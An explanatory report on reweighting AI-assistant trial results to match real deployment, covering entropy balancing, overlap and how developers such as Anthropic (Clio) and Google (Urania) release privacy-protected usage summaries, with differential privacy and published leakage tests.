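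Outcome modelling is this precise because it relies entirely on the regressions. In *Transporting Experimental Results with Entropy Balancing*, Josey, Berkowitz and colleagues (2020) simulated outcomes that had a curved relationship with the characteristics, then fitted straight lines to them. Outcome modelling missed the true effect of 8.9 by about 1.4, while weighting and doubly robust estimates were nearly unbiased. When the researchers left out an effect modifier, every method they tried was biased.

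### Effective sample size

Weighting loses precision because a few participants can end up determining most of the result. The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, which *Inverse Probability Weighting of Count Exposures in the Presence of Missing Data* (2026) describes as the size of an unweighted sample that would be equally precise:

effective sample size = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

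In the coding example, 100 participants have a weight of 5, 100 have a weight of 1 and 800 have a weight of 0.5. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,800, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,800, or about 357. If roughly half of the tasks succeed, the 95 percent interval for the trial's average effect runs from about −3 to +9 points. The interval for the transported effect of +11 is wider, from about +1 to +21.

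Losses of this size are common in medicine. *Re-randomization-probability weighting for population-adjusted comparisons of maintenance outcomes across trial designs* (2026) gives a synthetic example in which researchers weight an 800-person trial to resemble a competitor's. The effective sample size is 465, 342 or 277, depending on which part of the trial they use. In one of the main comparisons, where the true difference is 0.053, weighting still improves the estimate from 0.157 to 0.084.

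An evaluator should also check each arm separately, using the per-arm version of the formula in *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025). The total can look adequate even when a few people have most of the weight in one arm.

### When the developer releases only averages

Suppose the developer releases no rows, and its table shows only that novices do 60 percent of the tasks in deployment and that 70 percent of the tasks are routine. The evaluator can no longer average predictions made for each user or fit the logistic regression, because both require target rows. Chen, Chen and Yu (2022) call the usual modelling of participation "infeasible" in this setting in *Entropy Balancing for Causal Generalization with Target Sample Summary Information*.

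Outcome modelling still works in one special case. If the regressions are linear, the average of the predictions equals the prediction at the average, so the evaluator can insert the published averages directly. In the coding example, a linear regression on experience and task type finds that the effect is 15 points larger for novices and 18 points larger for routine tasks. Starting from the trial average of 3, the estimate for deployment is

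3 + 15 × (0.6 − 0.2) + 18 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 12.6

The true effect is 11 points. The regression gets it wrong because a routine task adds 10 points to the effect for a novice and 20 for an expert, while the regression assumes it adds the same amount for both.

### Entropy balancing step by step

*Entropy balancing* finds weights from the published averages alone. Jens Hainmueller devised it to make a control group resemble a treated group in studies without random assignment. Medical statisticians use a version called matching-adjusted indirect comparison to compare a company's drug with a competitor's when the competitor has published only summary tables. *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* (2025) describes this version as the most popular balancing method for comparing outside controls with a trial that has no control group.

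The evaluator gives each of the n participants in an arm a positive weight p_i, with all the weights adding up to 1. The weighted averages in the arm must equal the published ones:

Σ_i p_i h_k(z_i) = published average of h_k, for k = 1, …, K

Each h_k is a quantity the developer has averaged, such as years of experience or its square. It can also be 1 for people in some category and 0 for everyone else, which makes the average a share. In the coding example, h₁ is 1 for novices and h₂ is 1 for routine tasks, and the published averages are 0.6 and 0.7.

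Many sets of weights usually satisfy these constraints. The evaluator chooses the one that minimizes

Σ_i p_i log(n p_i),

which is zero when everyone has the same weight, 1/n, and grows as the weights become more uneven. This keeps the weights as even as the published averages allow.

The solution has a simple form. The standard method for minimizing under constraints introduces a number λ_k for each constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each p_i to zero. This makes log p_i equal to a constant plus λ₁h₁(z_i) + … + λ_K h_K(z_i), so

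p_i = exp(λ₁h₁(z_i) + … + λ_K h_K(z_i)) / Σ_l exp(λ₁h₁(z_l) + … + λ_K h_K(z_l))

The computer therefore has to find only K numbers, even with thousands of participants, and it can do so quickly because the problem is convex.

In the coding example, an expert with an unfamiliar task gets 0.3 times the weight of an average participant. Being a novice multiplies the weight by 6, and having a routine task multiplies it by 7/3. The weights are therefore 4.2 for novices with routine tasks, 1.8 for novices with unfamiliar tasks, 0.7 for experts with routine tasks and 0.3 for experts with unfamiliar tasks. The groups' weighted shares, in the same order, are 42, 18, 28 and 12 percent. These shares match both published averages, and the estimated effect is +11.8 points.

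Josey and colleagues balance each arm separately, which removes chance differences between the arms as well as differences from the target. In one of their simulations, with 1,000 people in the trial and 1,000 in the target, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.29 to 0.07. Trials usually record more characteristics than developers publish, and Chen and colleagues' method also makes the arms match each other on those extra characteristics. For example, an evaluator who has asked participants about their programming languages can use the answers to make the estimate more precise, even if the developer has published nothing about languages.

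### Why two different assumptions each suffice

Hainmueller proposed entropy balancing without a model of outcomes or of who takes part. Zhao and Percival (2015) showed in *Entropy balancing is doubly robust* that the method implicitly fits both. Their proof is for Hainmueller's original setting, but the argument also applies to transport.

Suppose the average outcome in an arm is linear in the quantities the developer has averaged, so that g(z) = b₀ + b₁h₁(z) + … + b_K h_K(z). The weighted average outcome is then b₀ plus the sum of each b_k times the weighted average of h_k. The constraints make the weighted averages of the h_k equal to the published ones, so the weighted average outcome equals the average outcome in the target, even if individual weights are badly wrong.

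Suppose instead that the logarithm of the density ratio is linear in the same quantities. The true weights then have the exponential form that entropy balancing produces. Only one set of weights of that form satisfies the constraints, so in a large sample entropy balancing finds the true weights, and the outcomes can depend on z in any way.

Neither assumption holds in the coding example, so the estimate is +11.8 points when the true effect is +11. The assistant's effects are not additive, and novices in deployment do routine tasks much more often than novices in the trial. If experts on unfamiliar tasks lost nothing from the assistant, the effects would be additive, and the estimate and the true effect would both be +13. If the developer published the shares of all four groups, entropy balancing would reproduce the weights in the table and give +11. The 0.8-point error is small next to the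 sampling error of about 10 points either way, but enrolling more participants would reduce only the sampling error.

Both assumptions also rely on the populations being alike in other respects, but to different degrees. Josey and colleagues point out that if the weights are right, people with the same characteristics need only have the same average *effect* in both populations. If the evaluator relies on linear outcomes instead, the outcomes in each arm have to match too. They therefore advise researchers to put more effort into getting the weights right.

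Josey and colleagues tried the method on a trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment in people with diabetes. Hispanic people made up 6.8 percent of the trial and 15.2 percent of the diabetes patients in a national survey. Weights from a logistic regression raised the trial's share to 22.3 percent, while entropy balancing matched the survey's share. In the trial, four-year mortality was 0.59 points higher with intensive treatment. The estimate for the national sample was 1.35 points lower with the logistic weights and 0.04 points lower with entropy balancing. All the intervals included zero, so the data don't show which estimate is closer to the truth, but the two weighted estimates differed by 1.31 points, more than the effect measured in the trial.

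### Uncertainty in the published averages

A published average usually comes from a sample, so it has sampling error. Josey and colleagues ran simulations in which the analysis ignored this error. With 10,000 people in the trial and 500 in the target sample, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true population effect in 29 percent of simulations. With 1,000 in the trial and 10,000 in the target sample, they contained it in 90 percent. An evaluator of an AI model is usually closer to the second situation, since developers can average over hundreds of thousands of conversations. Noise that a developer adds for privacy is a separate source of error, and a large sample does not necessarily make it negligible.

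Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026), in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*, derive a formula for the variance of the entropy-balancing estimate. It has one term for sampling error in the trial and another for sampling error in the published averages, which shrinks as the target sample grows. To calculate the second term, the evaluator needs to know how the characteristics vary together in the target, but developers rarely publish correlations. Sheng and colleagues estimate them from the reweighted trial participants.

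Sheng and colleagues' main contribution is to relax the assumption about the density ratio. In entropy balancing, the published averages determine which terms can appear in the weights. If the developer has not published how often novices do routine tasks, the weights cannot include a term for that combination. Their method lets the evaluator use any formula for the density ratio, including one with terms for unpublished combinations, as long as it has at most one more unknown parameter than there are published averages. The extra parameter is allowed because the weights must average 1.

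The coding example happens to suit this method. Experts divide their work evenly between routine and unfamiliar tasks, both in the trial and in deployment. An evaluator who knew this could use a formula with three parameters: a constant, a factor for novices and a further factor for novices on routine tasks. The two published shares then determine all three, and the estimate is +11. But the evaluator would have to learn how experts divide their work from another source. The weights from entropy balancing match the two shares equally well, so the evaluator cannot tell from the table which formula is right.

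The method treats the published averages as measurements that may be slightly off. It estimates the true averages φ together with the parameters, by minimizing

Σ_i n q_i log(n q_i) + (m/2) (φ̂ − φ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (φ̂ − φ)

The q_i are probabilities for the n trial participants, φ̂ is the list of published averages, m is the size of the target sample, and V is an estimate of how the averaged quantities vary and covary. The density ratio appears in the constraints, which require the reweighted trial to match φ. The second term penalizes moving φ away from the published averages. This penalty grows with m, so φ stays close to the published averages when they come from a large sample.

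Sheng and colleagues compared the new method with entropy balancing on simulated data with four published averages. When the log density ratio was linear in the averaged quantities, both methods gave intervals that contained the truth about 95 percent of the time, and the new method was sometimes more precise. The researchers then made the density ratio depend on a combination of two characteristics that was not among the averages. With 500 people in the source sample and 250 in the target, the entropy-balancing intervals contained the truth 84 percent of the time. With 1,000 in each, this fell to 66 percent because the intervals narrowed around an estimate that was still wrong. The new method stayed close to 95 percent, but the researchers had given it the correct formula for the density ratio. With a wrong formula, its bias was comparable to that of entropy balancing.

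Their test on real data used US cancer registries, which record deaths, so the predictions could be checked. They used data on 3,140 breast cancer patients from high-income areas to predict deaths over two years among 1,395 patients from low-income areas, using only seven averages from the low-income group. There was no treatment to compare, so this tested transporting an average outcome. An evaluator would do the same for each arm of a trial.

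Entropy balancing brought the prediction closer to the actual death rates but left a gap. Sheng and colleagues then tried adding combinations of tumour size with other characteristics to the density ratio. They had room for one combination because they had left out two characteristics that barely differed between the groups. Using a statistical test, they rejected the combinations of tumour size with cancer stage and with oestrogen-receptor status, but not the combination with age. When they included tumour size combined with age, the predictions were close to the actual rates, which fell within the 95 percent intervals.

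This is encouraging, but it is one example, and the test is not very demanding. It requires more constraints than parameters, and here there was only one extra, with eight constraints and seven parameters. An evaluator with only a few published averages often couldn't run the test at all.

### What if the trial had no novices?

All these methods require overlap between the trial and the target. If the coding trial had enrolled only experts, no set of weights could make 60 percent of the participants novices. Entropy balancing would have no solution, and the software would return a convergence error.

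The evaluator can at least see this failure. Dropping the constraint on experience and matching only the task types would give an estimate of +4 points. That estimate assumes that novices respond as experts do, and in this example it is 7 points too low. Without any assumption about novices, the effect on them could be anywhere from −100 to +100 points. Since the effect on experts in deployment averages zero, the overall effect could be anywhere from −60 to +60 points.

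Regression can produce an estimate where weighting fails. If the trial had recorded years of experience, and its participants had between 5 and 20, the evaluator could extend the fitted line down to zero years. Josey and colleagues note that this is why regression works better than weighting when overlap is poor. But no participant's result would show whether the line stays straight below five years, and it may well not if the tool helps novices in a different way from experts.

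Published averages can also hide a lack of overlap. Suppose the trial had included novices on routine tasks but none on unfamiliar ones. Entropy balancing could still match the two published shares by giving 60 percent of the weight to novices on routine tasks, 10 percent to experts on routine tasks and 30 percent to experts on unfamiliar ones. The estimated effect would be +10, and nothing in the result would show that a tenth of real use had no counterpart in the trial. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) says that researchers can check overlap from the weights, but this check can miss whole groups when only averages are available.

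The trial and target populations can also overlap only slightly. If the trial had included 10 novices on routine tasks instead of 100, each of them would need a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would fall to about 40. Josey and colleagues simulated poor overlap with 200 trial participants and a target sample of 500, and arm-by-arm entropy balancing found a solution in only 49 percent of runs.

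When a group is missing from the trial, an evaluator can estimate the effect for only the groups that are present. A trial without novices can still be used to estimate the effect on experts, which is zero on average in this example. Su, Rytgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient estimation of target population treatment effect from multiple source trials*, warn that a population trimmed to fit the data may not correspond to any real group of people. Readers will recognize experts as a group, but most of the use comes from other people. When the trial and the target population overlap only thinly, *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) offers a compromise: researchers change the target on some characteristics and keep the rest. For example, an evaluator could match the real mix of tasks but accept a smaller share of novices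 than the real one.

Su and colleagues pool several trials, so that one can include the kinds of people another lacks. Their method requires only that the effect be the same across trials for people with the same characteristics, so overall success rates can differ. If the first trial has no novices, a second trial with novices would fill the gap, provided it tested the same version of the assistant.

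The problem is easier to avoid during recruitment. If the evaluator had known the deployment shares beforehand and enrolled participants in the same proportions, every weight would have been 1 and the effective sample size would have been the full 1,000.

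## What does an outside evaluator receive in place of the logs?

An evaluator who wants to match a trial to deployment, by recruitment or by weighting, needs a description of deployment that only the developer can produce. Anthropic has published the fullest account of how it produces one, using a system it first called Clio and now calls Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how language models read the conversations while people see only descriptions of large groups of them. In 2026 Anthropic ran the system for three outside teams. Google has a similar system called Urania, which adds random noise to meet a mathematical standard of privacy.

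### One conversation's path through Clio

Suppose a bakery owner who is new to programming asks Claude why a script that sorts the shop's orders keeps crashing. The owner pastes in an error message containing a customer's name, tries Claude's fix, pastes in a second error, gets another fix and doesn't reply. The steps below show how Clio would process this conversation.

If a conversation is randomly sampled for a study, a language model reads it and answers a set of questions, which Anthropic calls *facets*. One facet might be "What task is the user working on?", which the model answers in a sentence. Another might be how experienced the user is, which the model answers from a fixed list. Ordinary software computes facets such as the number of messages. The model has instructions to leave out personal details, so its sentence about the task might be "debug a script that sorts orders for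 a small food business".

Most of the information is lost when the model extracts facets from each conversation. If no facet records whether the user tested the fix, nobody can find out later. The model can also misread the conversation, and Tamkin and colleagues mention invented details, slang and sarcasm as likely sources of error. Clio analyzes only the conversation, so its output can't show whether the owner stopped writing because the script worked or because they gave up.

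Clio next converts each sentence into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that puts sentences with similar meanings close together. It then groups the embeddings using *k-means*, which starts with k provisional centres, assigns each sentence to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its sentences, and repeats those last two steps until the groups stop changing. The bakery conversation might join thousands of others about short scripts that don't run. For a facet with fixed answers, Clio skips the grouping and counts the answers.

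Each conversation goes into only one cluster per facet. If the owner had also asked for help with a letter to a supplier, the record would probably mention the script or the letter, but not both. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that roughly 10 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer website, cover more than one topic.

Another model reads a sample of the sentences in each cluster, compares them with sentences from other clusters, and writes a title and a short description. The bakery conversation is counted in a cluster titled something like "Debug Python scripts for data processing". The owner's inexperience only adds one to the count of "beginner" in the experience facet. Clio can also arrange thousands of clusters under a few dozen broad headings.

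The *minimum-size rule* then removes clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. Clio checks both because one busy person could fill a cluster alone. Anthropic sometimes merges small clusters instead of dropping them, so a released category may combine unrelated activities. Finally, a model checks the descriptions for private information and deletes any cluster whose description contains any. For the outside teams, Anthropic's staff also read every description before release. A researcher receives the titles, the descriptions and the number of conversations in each category.

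Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew. It recovered the broad topic categories with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. When they checked Clio's output on real conversations by hand, about 3 percent of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their cluster. The share of conversations Clio reports for each broad topic is therefore probably accurate enough to build weights from. Clio is also cheap to run, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

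### Which joint tables survive?

The evaluator in the earlier coding example needs to know how often novices bring routine tasks, and to which version of the model. Clio contains this information because it records one answer to every facet for each conversation, but Anthropic keeps those records. The evaluator gets only totals for each facet and, at best, a breakdown of one facet by another.

Anthropic's privacy document gives an example of such a breakdown, a cluster of 100 conversations with 70 percent "low" frustration and 29 percent "medium". A table of experience by task could have the same form. The minimum-size rule also applies to these combinations, so the rarest are missing. A reader can sometimes work out a missing entry by elimination. In this example, the last conversation must be "high". If two entries are missing, the reader learns only their sum. Anthropic does not regard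 such an inference as a privacy harm unless it exposes someone.

A three-way table leaves far fewer conversations in each cell. Three levels of experience, 50 tasks and four model versions make 600 cells. With 250,000 conversations, the average cell would hold about 417, but most conversations would involve common tasks, so many cells would fall below the minimum.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) argue in *SHIP* that a further problem with clusters built from free text is that the clusters mix several characteristics, so they don't show how those characteristics are jointly distributed. For example, a cluster called "Help beginners with programming homework" combines a type of user with a type of task. Its size doesn't show what share of all programming requests comes from beginners, because beginners also appear in other clusters.

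An evaluator can get around part of this by asking about the combination directly. A single facet could offer the answers "novice, routine task", "novice, unfamiliar task", "expert, routine task", "expert, unfamiliar task" and "cannot tell". The counts would form the joint table. In the coding example, that table gave the correct effect of 11 points, while separate shares for experience and task gave 11.8. The evaluator can also use the sample's dates to distinguish model versions. Anthropic chose one team's sampling window to straddle the release of a new Claude model, so the team could compare use before and after. But the evaluator has to plan all this before the run, because it cannot cross-tabulate the results afterwards.

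### The pilot of 2026

Anthropic (2026) believes its pilot was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. In February 2026, Anthropic began partnerships with METR, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab. It already knew all three groups and trusted them to cope with a rough first version.

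Each team wrote its own facets and tried them on WildChat, the public collection of conversations, where it could compare the model's answers with the text. After a last round of changes, Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the facets, and Anthropic ran them on its own servers at its own expense. Each team got results from a separate sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford and Oxford samples came from Claude.ai, and METR's came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

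All the conversations came from people on the Free, Pro and Max consumer plans. Anthropic left out its business plans and everyone who uses Claude through the API. The Claude Code sample covered only those consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. An evaluator would learn nothing from the pilot about employees who use Claude through a company account.

The agreements let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the teams could publish whatever they found, including results inconvenient for Anthropic. The company's Societal Impacts team, which ran the pilot, had the final say on what data to share. It edited or removed some of the free-text clusters and told the researchers why each time.

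| Team | Share of clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one facet, which Anthropic withdrew entirely because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions. In the Stanford data, the affected clusters were more than twice the average size. These losses hardly matter for studying how people write code, but they matter more for studying misuse, because Anthropic released most clusters about prohibited activities but withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards.

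The teams then had about 60 days to analyse the results and write a first draft. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the drafts described its tool. It has since published the results the teams received. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, the results total 2,077 rows, or roughly one for every 360 conversations.

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (Stanford, 2026) reports that people led the work in 72 percent of conversations and tried to recover in 78.7 percent of the conversations that had friction. In Oxford's early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back more when it refused, though counts like these can't establish which caused which. METR was still estimating how much time coding agents save.

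### How far can the categories be trusted?

Much of the written guidance Anthropic gave the teams on reading the results consists of warnings. If a facet requires an answer for every conversation, the model will give one even when the conversation contains no evidence. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a facet covers the user's attitude to running, and someone who asks for book recommendations might be classified as disliking running on the grounds that readers prefer to sit still. Similarly, a facet on programming experience could misclassify a beginner as an expert if they paste in expert code from a website.

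Forced answers are most misleading in studies of harm. A model that must name a problem in every conversation will name one, however trivial, and the results will make ordinary use look alarming. Anthropic advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to pick out the relevant conversations with a separate classifier before grouping them.

The labels also tend to overstate harm. The instructions for naming clusters slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to mention a problem in unclear cases. It can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". A cluster's name often reflects its most worrying conversations, so the cluster's size is a poor estimate of how many conversations were harmful.

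Cluster sizes are unreliable even for harmless topics. The model may phrase the same request in different ways, and k-means may then spread one topic over several clusters or combine several small topics in one cluster. Two runs on the same data give different clusters. For example, one run might put 6 percent of conversations under "Debug Python scripts", and the next might split them between two clusters that also contain other requests. Weights based on those clusters would change even though real use had not.

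Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is and free-text clusters to find out what each category contains. This suits an evaluator because the weighting methods require each category's share, and each category must mean the same thing in the trial and in deployment.

Fixed categories still depend on the model's judgment, and the published accuracy figures cover only facets about the topic of a conversation. Anthropic tells researchers not to cite those figures in support of facets about the model's behaviour or the user's feelings. An evaluator who wants to weight trial results by task and user experience would have accuracy figures for the task labels but not for the experience labels.

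The evaluator could test the experience label on its own participants. It knows from recruitment which of them are beginners, so it can ask a model the same question about the trial conversations and count the errors. The error rate would apply to deployment only if real users reveal as much about themselves as participants do.

Testing the questions on WildChat was meant to catch bad ones, but WildChat leans towards casual use, so some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic's researchers deal with this by revising a question many times over several weeks. The outside teams couldn't, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. The mistakes were also hard to notice because nobody could read the conversations behind a category.

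### What a formal guarantee costs

Clio's privacy depends largely on language models following instructions to omit personal details. Tamkin and colleagues thought a formal privacy guarantee would be difficult because Clio releases free text. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) solved this problem at Google in *URANIA* by writing the text from noisy counts instead of conversations.

The guarantee is *differential privacy*. Take two datasets that are identical except that one includes the bakery owner's conversation. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every set E of possible releases,

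Pr[M(data with the conversation) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(data without it) ∈ E] + δ,

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. The number ε, or epsilon, limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any release, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With an epsilon of 0.04 and no allowance, the probabilities differ by at most about 4 percent, so the release reveals almost nothing about whether the owner's conversation was there. With an epsilon of 5 they can differ by a factor of 148.

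Urania begins like Clio, with a summary and an embedding of each conversation. It then runs a version of k-means that adds noise and releases only the centres of the clusters. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, adds noise to the size of each cluster, and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model chooses up to five words per conversation from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the count for each word and keeps the words with the highest noisy counts. A model writes the cluster's description from these words alone.

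The epsilons of the stages add up to a total for the whole release. No computation on the noisy results can weaken the guarantee, so it holds even if the model that writes the description ignores its instructions. That model never sees the customer's name in the bakery conversation. The word list has to be safe too, so Urania takes it either from public conversations or from private ones through another noisy selection.

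The noise sometimes makes an empty cluster appear large enough to publish, and Urania then describes it with words chosen at random.

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured what share of the simplified Clio's topics also appeared in Urania's output. Each total epsilon below includes 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the word list.

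| Total epsilon | Share of topics that Urania covered |
|---|---|
| No privacy limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at an epsilon of 17 to about 300 at a stricter epsilon of 5. Even at 17, the privacy protection is weak for the detail lost, since the guarantee formally allows the probability of a given output to differ by a factor of 24 million depending on whether one record is included. Lowering epsilon from 17 to 14 cut the number of clusters by 11 percent but topic coverage by 36 percent. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering leaves out certain kinds of conversation, though they could not tell which. An evaluator would have to worry that the model's effect is unusual in those conversations.

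Language models acting as judges nevertheless chose Urania's descriptions over the simplified Clio's in 62 to 70 percent of comparisons. Liu and colleagues suggest that a few common words make a summary more focused. But when a model scored the descriptions separately for how well they summarized the original conversations, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5. A readable description also does little to help someone who needs to know how common each task is.

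Google has since used Urania on a much larger scale. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people created or edited images with Gemini. The study sorted the conversations into about 800 clusters, had a model answer 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, and published the results by cluster. It dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations.

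The total epsilon was at most 0.04, less than a hundredth of the strictest setting in the earlier experiments. Large datasets make it easier to keep epsilon this low, because the noise needed to hide one conversation does not grow with the number of conversations. Random sampling also helps, since any given conversation may not be in the data. Tucker-Ray and colleagues say that the noise in their vocabulary measures still rules out precise comparisons between types of use.

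Their results pair the task with a characteristic of the conversation, which is roughly the form an evaluator would want. Characteristics of the user were much harder to obtain. When the model classified whether someone was working as a professional or for a small business, it could choose "not applicable", and it did so for nearly nine in ten of the product images. Allowing that choice avoids the forced answers that Anthropic warns about, but an evaluator cannot weight by a trait that is blank for most users.

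Urania's guarantee also covers each conversation rather than each person. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that someone with many conversations can influence both the clustering and several of the counts. For a person with 20 conversations in the data, an epsilon of 0.04 becomes 0.8. 2026 slides published by the computing association USENIX describe another Google system, which limits each person's contribution and applies its guarantee to each person, with an epsilon of 1, when it discovers new labels.

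Differential privacy can in principle give an evaluator rows of data, which neither Clio nor Urania provides. Chen, Ni and colleagues propose a system that sorts every conversation into categories on several characteristics. It then takes noisy counts of small combinations, such as task by experience, and generates an artificial table that approximately reproduces them. An evaluator could use the artificial rows much like real ones if the counts included the combinations that matter. On WildChat, a model using this table was on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate at answering factual questions about the conversations than when it used the best existing method. OpenAI's published study of ChatGPT use also sorted conversations into fixed categories, which preserves joint tables, but it had no formal privacy guarantee.

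### What tests of leakage found

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. Before Anthropic published the pilot's results, it asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to uncover private information from them. The testers had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credit. They would succeed if they linked a person to their use of Claude, inferred something sensitive about a person or small group, or exposed an organization's secret plans.

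They did not manage any of these, but they connected one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained phrases specific to that project. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the project, and it kept the cluster.

Summaries that quote people are much riskier. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations, then had software describe each cluster by quoting examples. Planted strings appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta then required at least 25 conversations per cluster and automatically deleted anything that looked like an identifier. The leaks stopped, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. Clio paraphrases instead of quoting, so its descriptions should leak far less,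 but a minimum-size rule can remove just as many of its clusters when the sample is small.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested a local copy of Clio against an outsider who knows a few facts about someone and can add conversations to the data. Their targets were synthetic medical conversations, which they mixed with real ones from WildChat. With Claude models running the system, the outsider could identify the target's disease with confidence in 26 percent of cases with 1,000 conversations, 8 percent with 10,000 and 2 percent with 100,000. The model meant to catch private information in the summaries did not flag any of the successful leaks they gave it.

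The researchers ran the same test on a version of Urania with a very loose epsilon of 25. In the version with Claude models, 48 percent of the outsider's confident answers were correct, compared with all of them for Clio. Peter Kairouz, one of the three researchers, also helped design Urania, but the result is what we would expect from the theory.

Anthropic and its critics disagree about how realistic this outsider is. When Anthropic drew up its privacy rules, it judged that planting conversations was possible but far too difficult for the reward. It reasoned that the outsider would not know the study's question or sample dates until the study was over, and that the planted conversations would have to be picked in a random sample from an enormous volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that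 the Imperial College audit did not consider this case.

The pilot's samples were larger than any in the experiments and came from far more traffic, so the chance that an attack would succeed against any one user was probably well below 2 percent. But without a formal guarantee, nobody can say how far below. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, mainly to stop descriptions from identifying particular tools. Small categories, such as beginners with unusual tasks, will disappear first, and a trial may well find its largest or most harmful effects in those groups.

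## How much error do noise, suppression and coarse categories add?

A developer's summaries can distort an evaluator's estimate if the developer adds random noise to the counts, leaves out small cells, publishes separate totals instead of a joint table, or relies on a model that mislabels some users. The coding example shows how much each problem changes the estimate. The table assumes that the trial measured the effect in each group exactly, so any difference from the true effect of +11 points comes from the summaries.

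| Programmer and task | Effect (points) | True share | One cell hidden | Only totals published | Experience mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, routine | +20 | 50% | 55.6% | 42% | 42% |
| Novice, unfamiliar | +10 | 10% | hidden | 18% | 10% |
| Expert, routine | +10 | 20% | 22.2% | 28% | 28% |
| Expert, unfamiliar | −10 | 20% | 22.2% | 12% | 20% |
| **Estimated effect** | | **+11** | **+11.1** | **+11.8** | **+10.2** |

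Noise has no column because it would change these shares only in about the sixth decimal place.

### Random noise

In its strict form, without the allowance for exceptions, differential privacy lets one record change the probability of any release by a factor of at most e^ε. The usual way to achieve this for a count is the *Laplace mechanism*, which Guha and Reiter (2024), in *Differentially Private Estimation of Weighted Average Treatment Effects for Binary Outcomes*, explain along with the rules for adding up epsilons. The developer works out the *sensitivity* s, the most that one record can change the published statistic, and adds a random number drawn from the density

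(1/2λ) · e^(−|x|/λ), with scale λ = s/ε.

This density peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Removing one record moves the peak by at most s, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(s/λ). Since λ = s/ε, that factor is e^ε, as the guarantee requires.

Suppose the developer counts 250,000 conversations in the four cells and chooses an epsilon of 1. Removing a conversation lowers one count by 1, so the sensitivity is 1 and each count gets noise of scale 1. Noise of this scale is larger than 3 in either direction only 5 percent of the time. If the sample size is public, the error in the estimated effect is

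(20L₁ + 10L₂ + 10L₃ − 10L₄) / 250,000,

where L₁ to L₄ are the four random numbers. A Laplace variable has variance 2λ², so the standard deviation of this error is

√(2 × (400 + 100 + 100 + 100)) / 250,000 ≈ 0.00015 points.

The 250,000 conversations are a random sample, and sampling alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.023 points, 150 times as much.

A guarantee that protects people instead of single conversations requires more noise. Removing a user with 100 conversations can change the counts by 100 in total, so the noise scale rises to 100 and the typical error to 0.015 points. If epsilon is also as low as the 0.04 in Google's study of image requests, the error reaches 0.37 points. A developer can reduce the error by counting only the first few conversations from each user, but that changes the mix of tasks if heavy users do different work.

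Adding cells to a table adds little error, because each conversation still belongs to only one cell and the developer doesn't have to divide epsilon among them. With 600 cells and effects of similar size, the typical error is about 0.002 points. Separate tables of the same conversations add more error because their epsilons add up. If the developer published 50 such tables under a total epsilon of 1, each would get an epsilon of 0.02, and an estimate from one table would have a typical error of 0.0075 points.

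The method fails when there are more cells than conversations. With a million cells and 250,000 conversations, at least 750,000 cells are empty, and noise makes half of these counts positive and half negative. If the developer sets the negative counts to zero, the table gains about 375,000 conversations that never took place, spread evenly over the empty cells. A table can have far more than a million cells. *Assessing Utility of Differential Privacy for RCTs* (Webb, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) calculates that seven yes-or-no variables and seven numerical ones, each divided into ten ranges, make 1.28 billion combinations.

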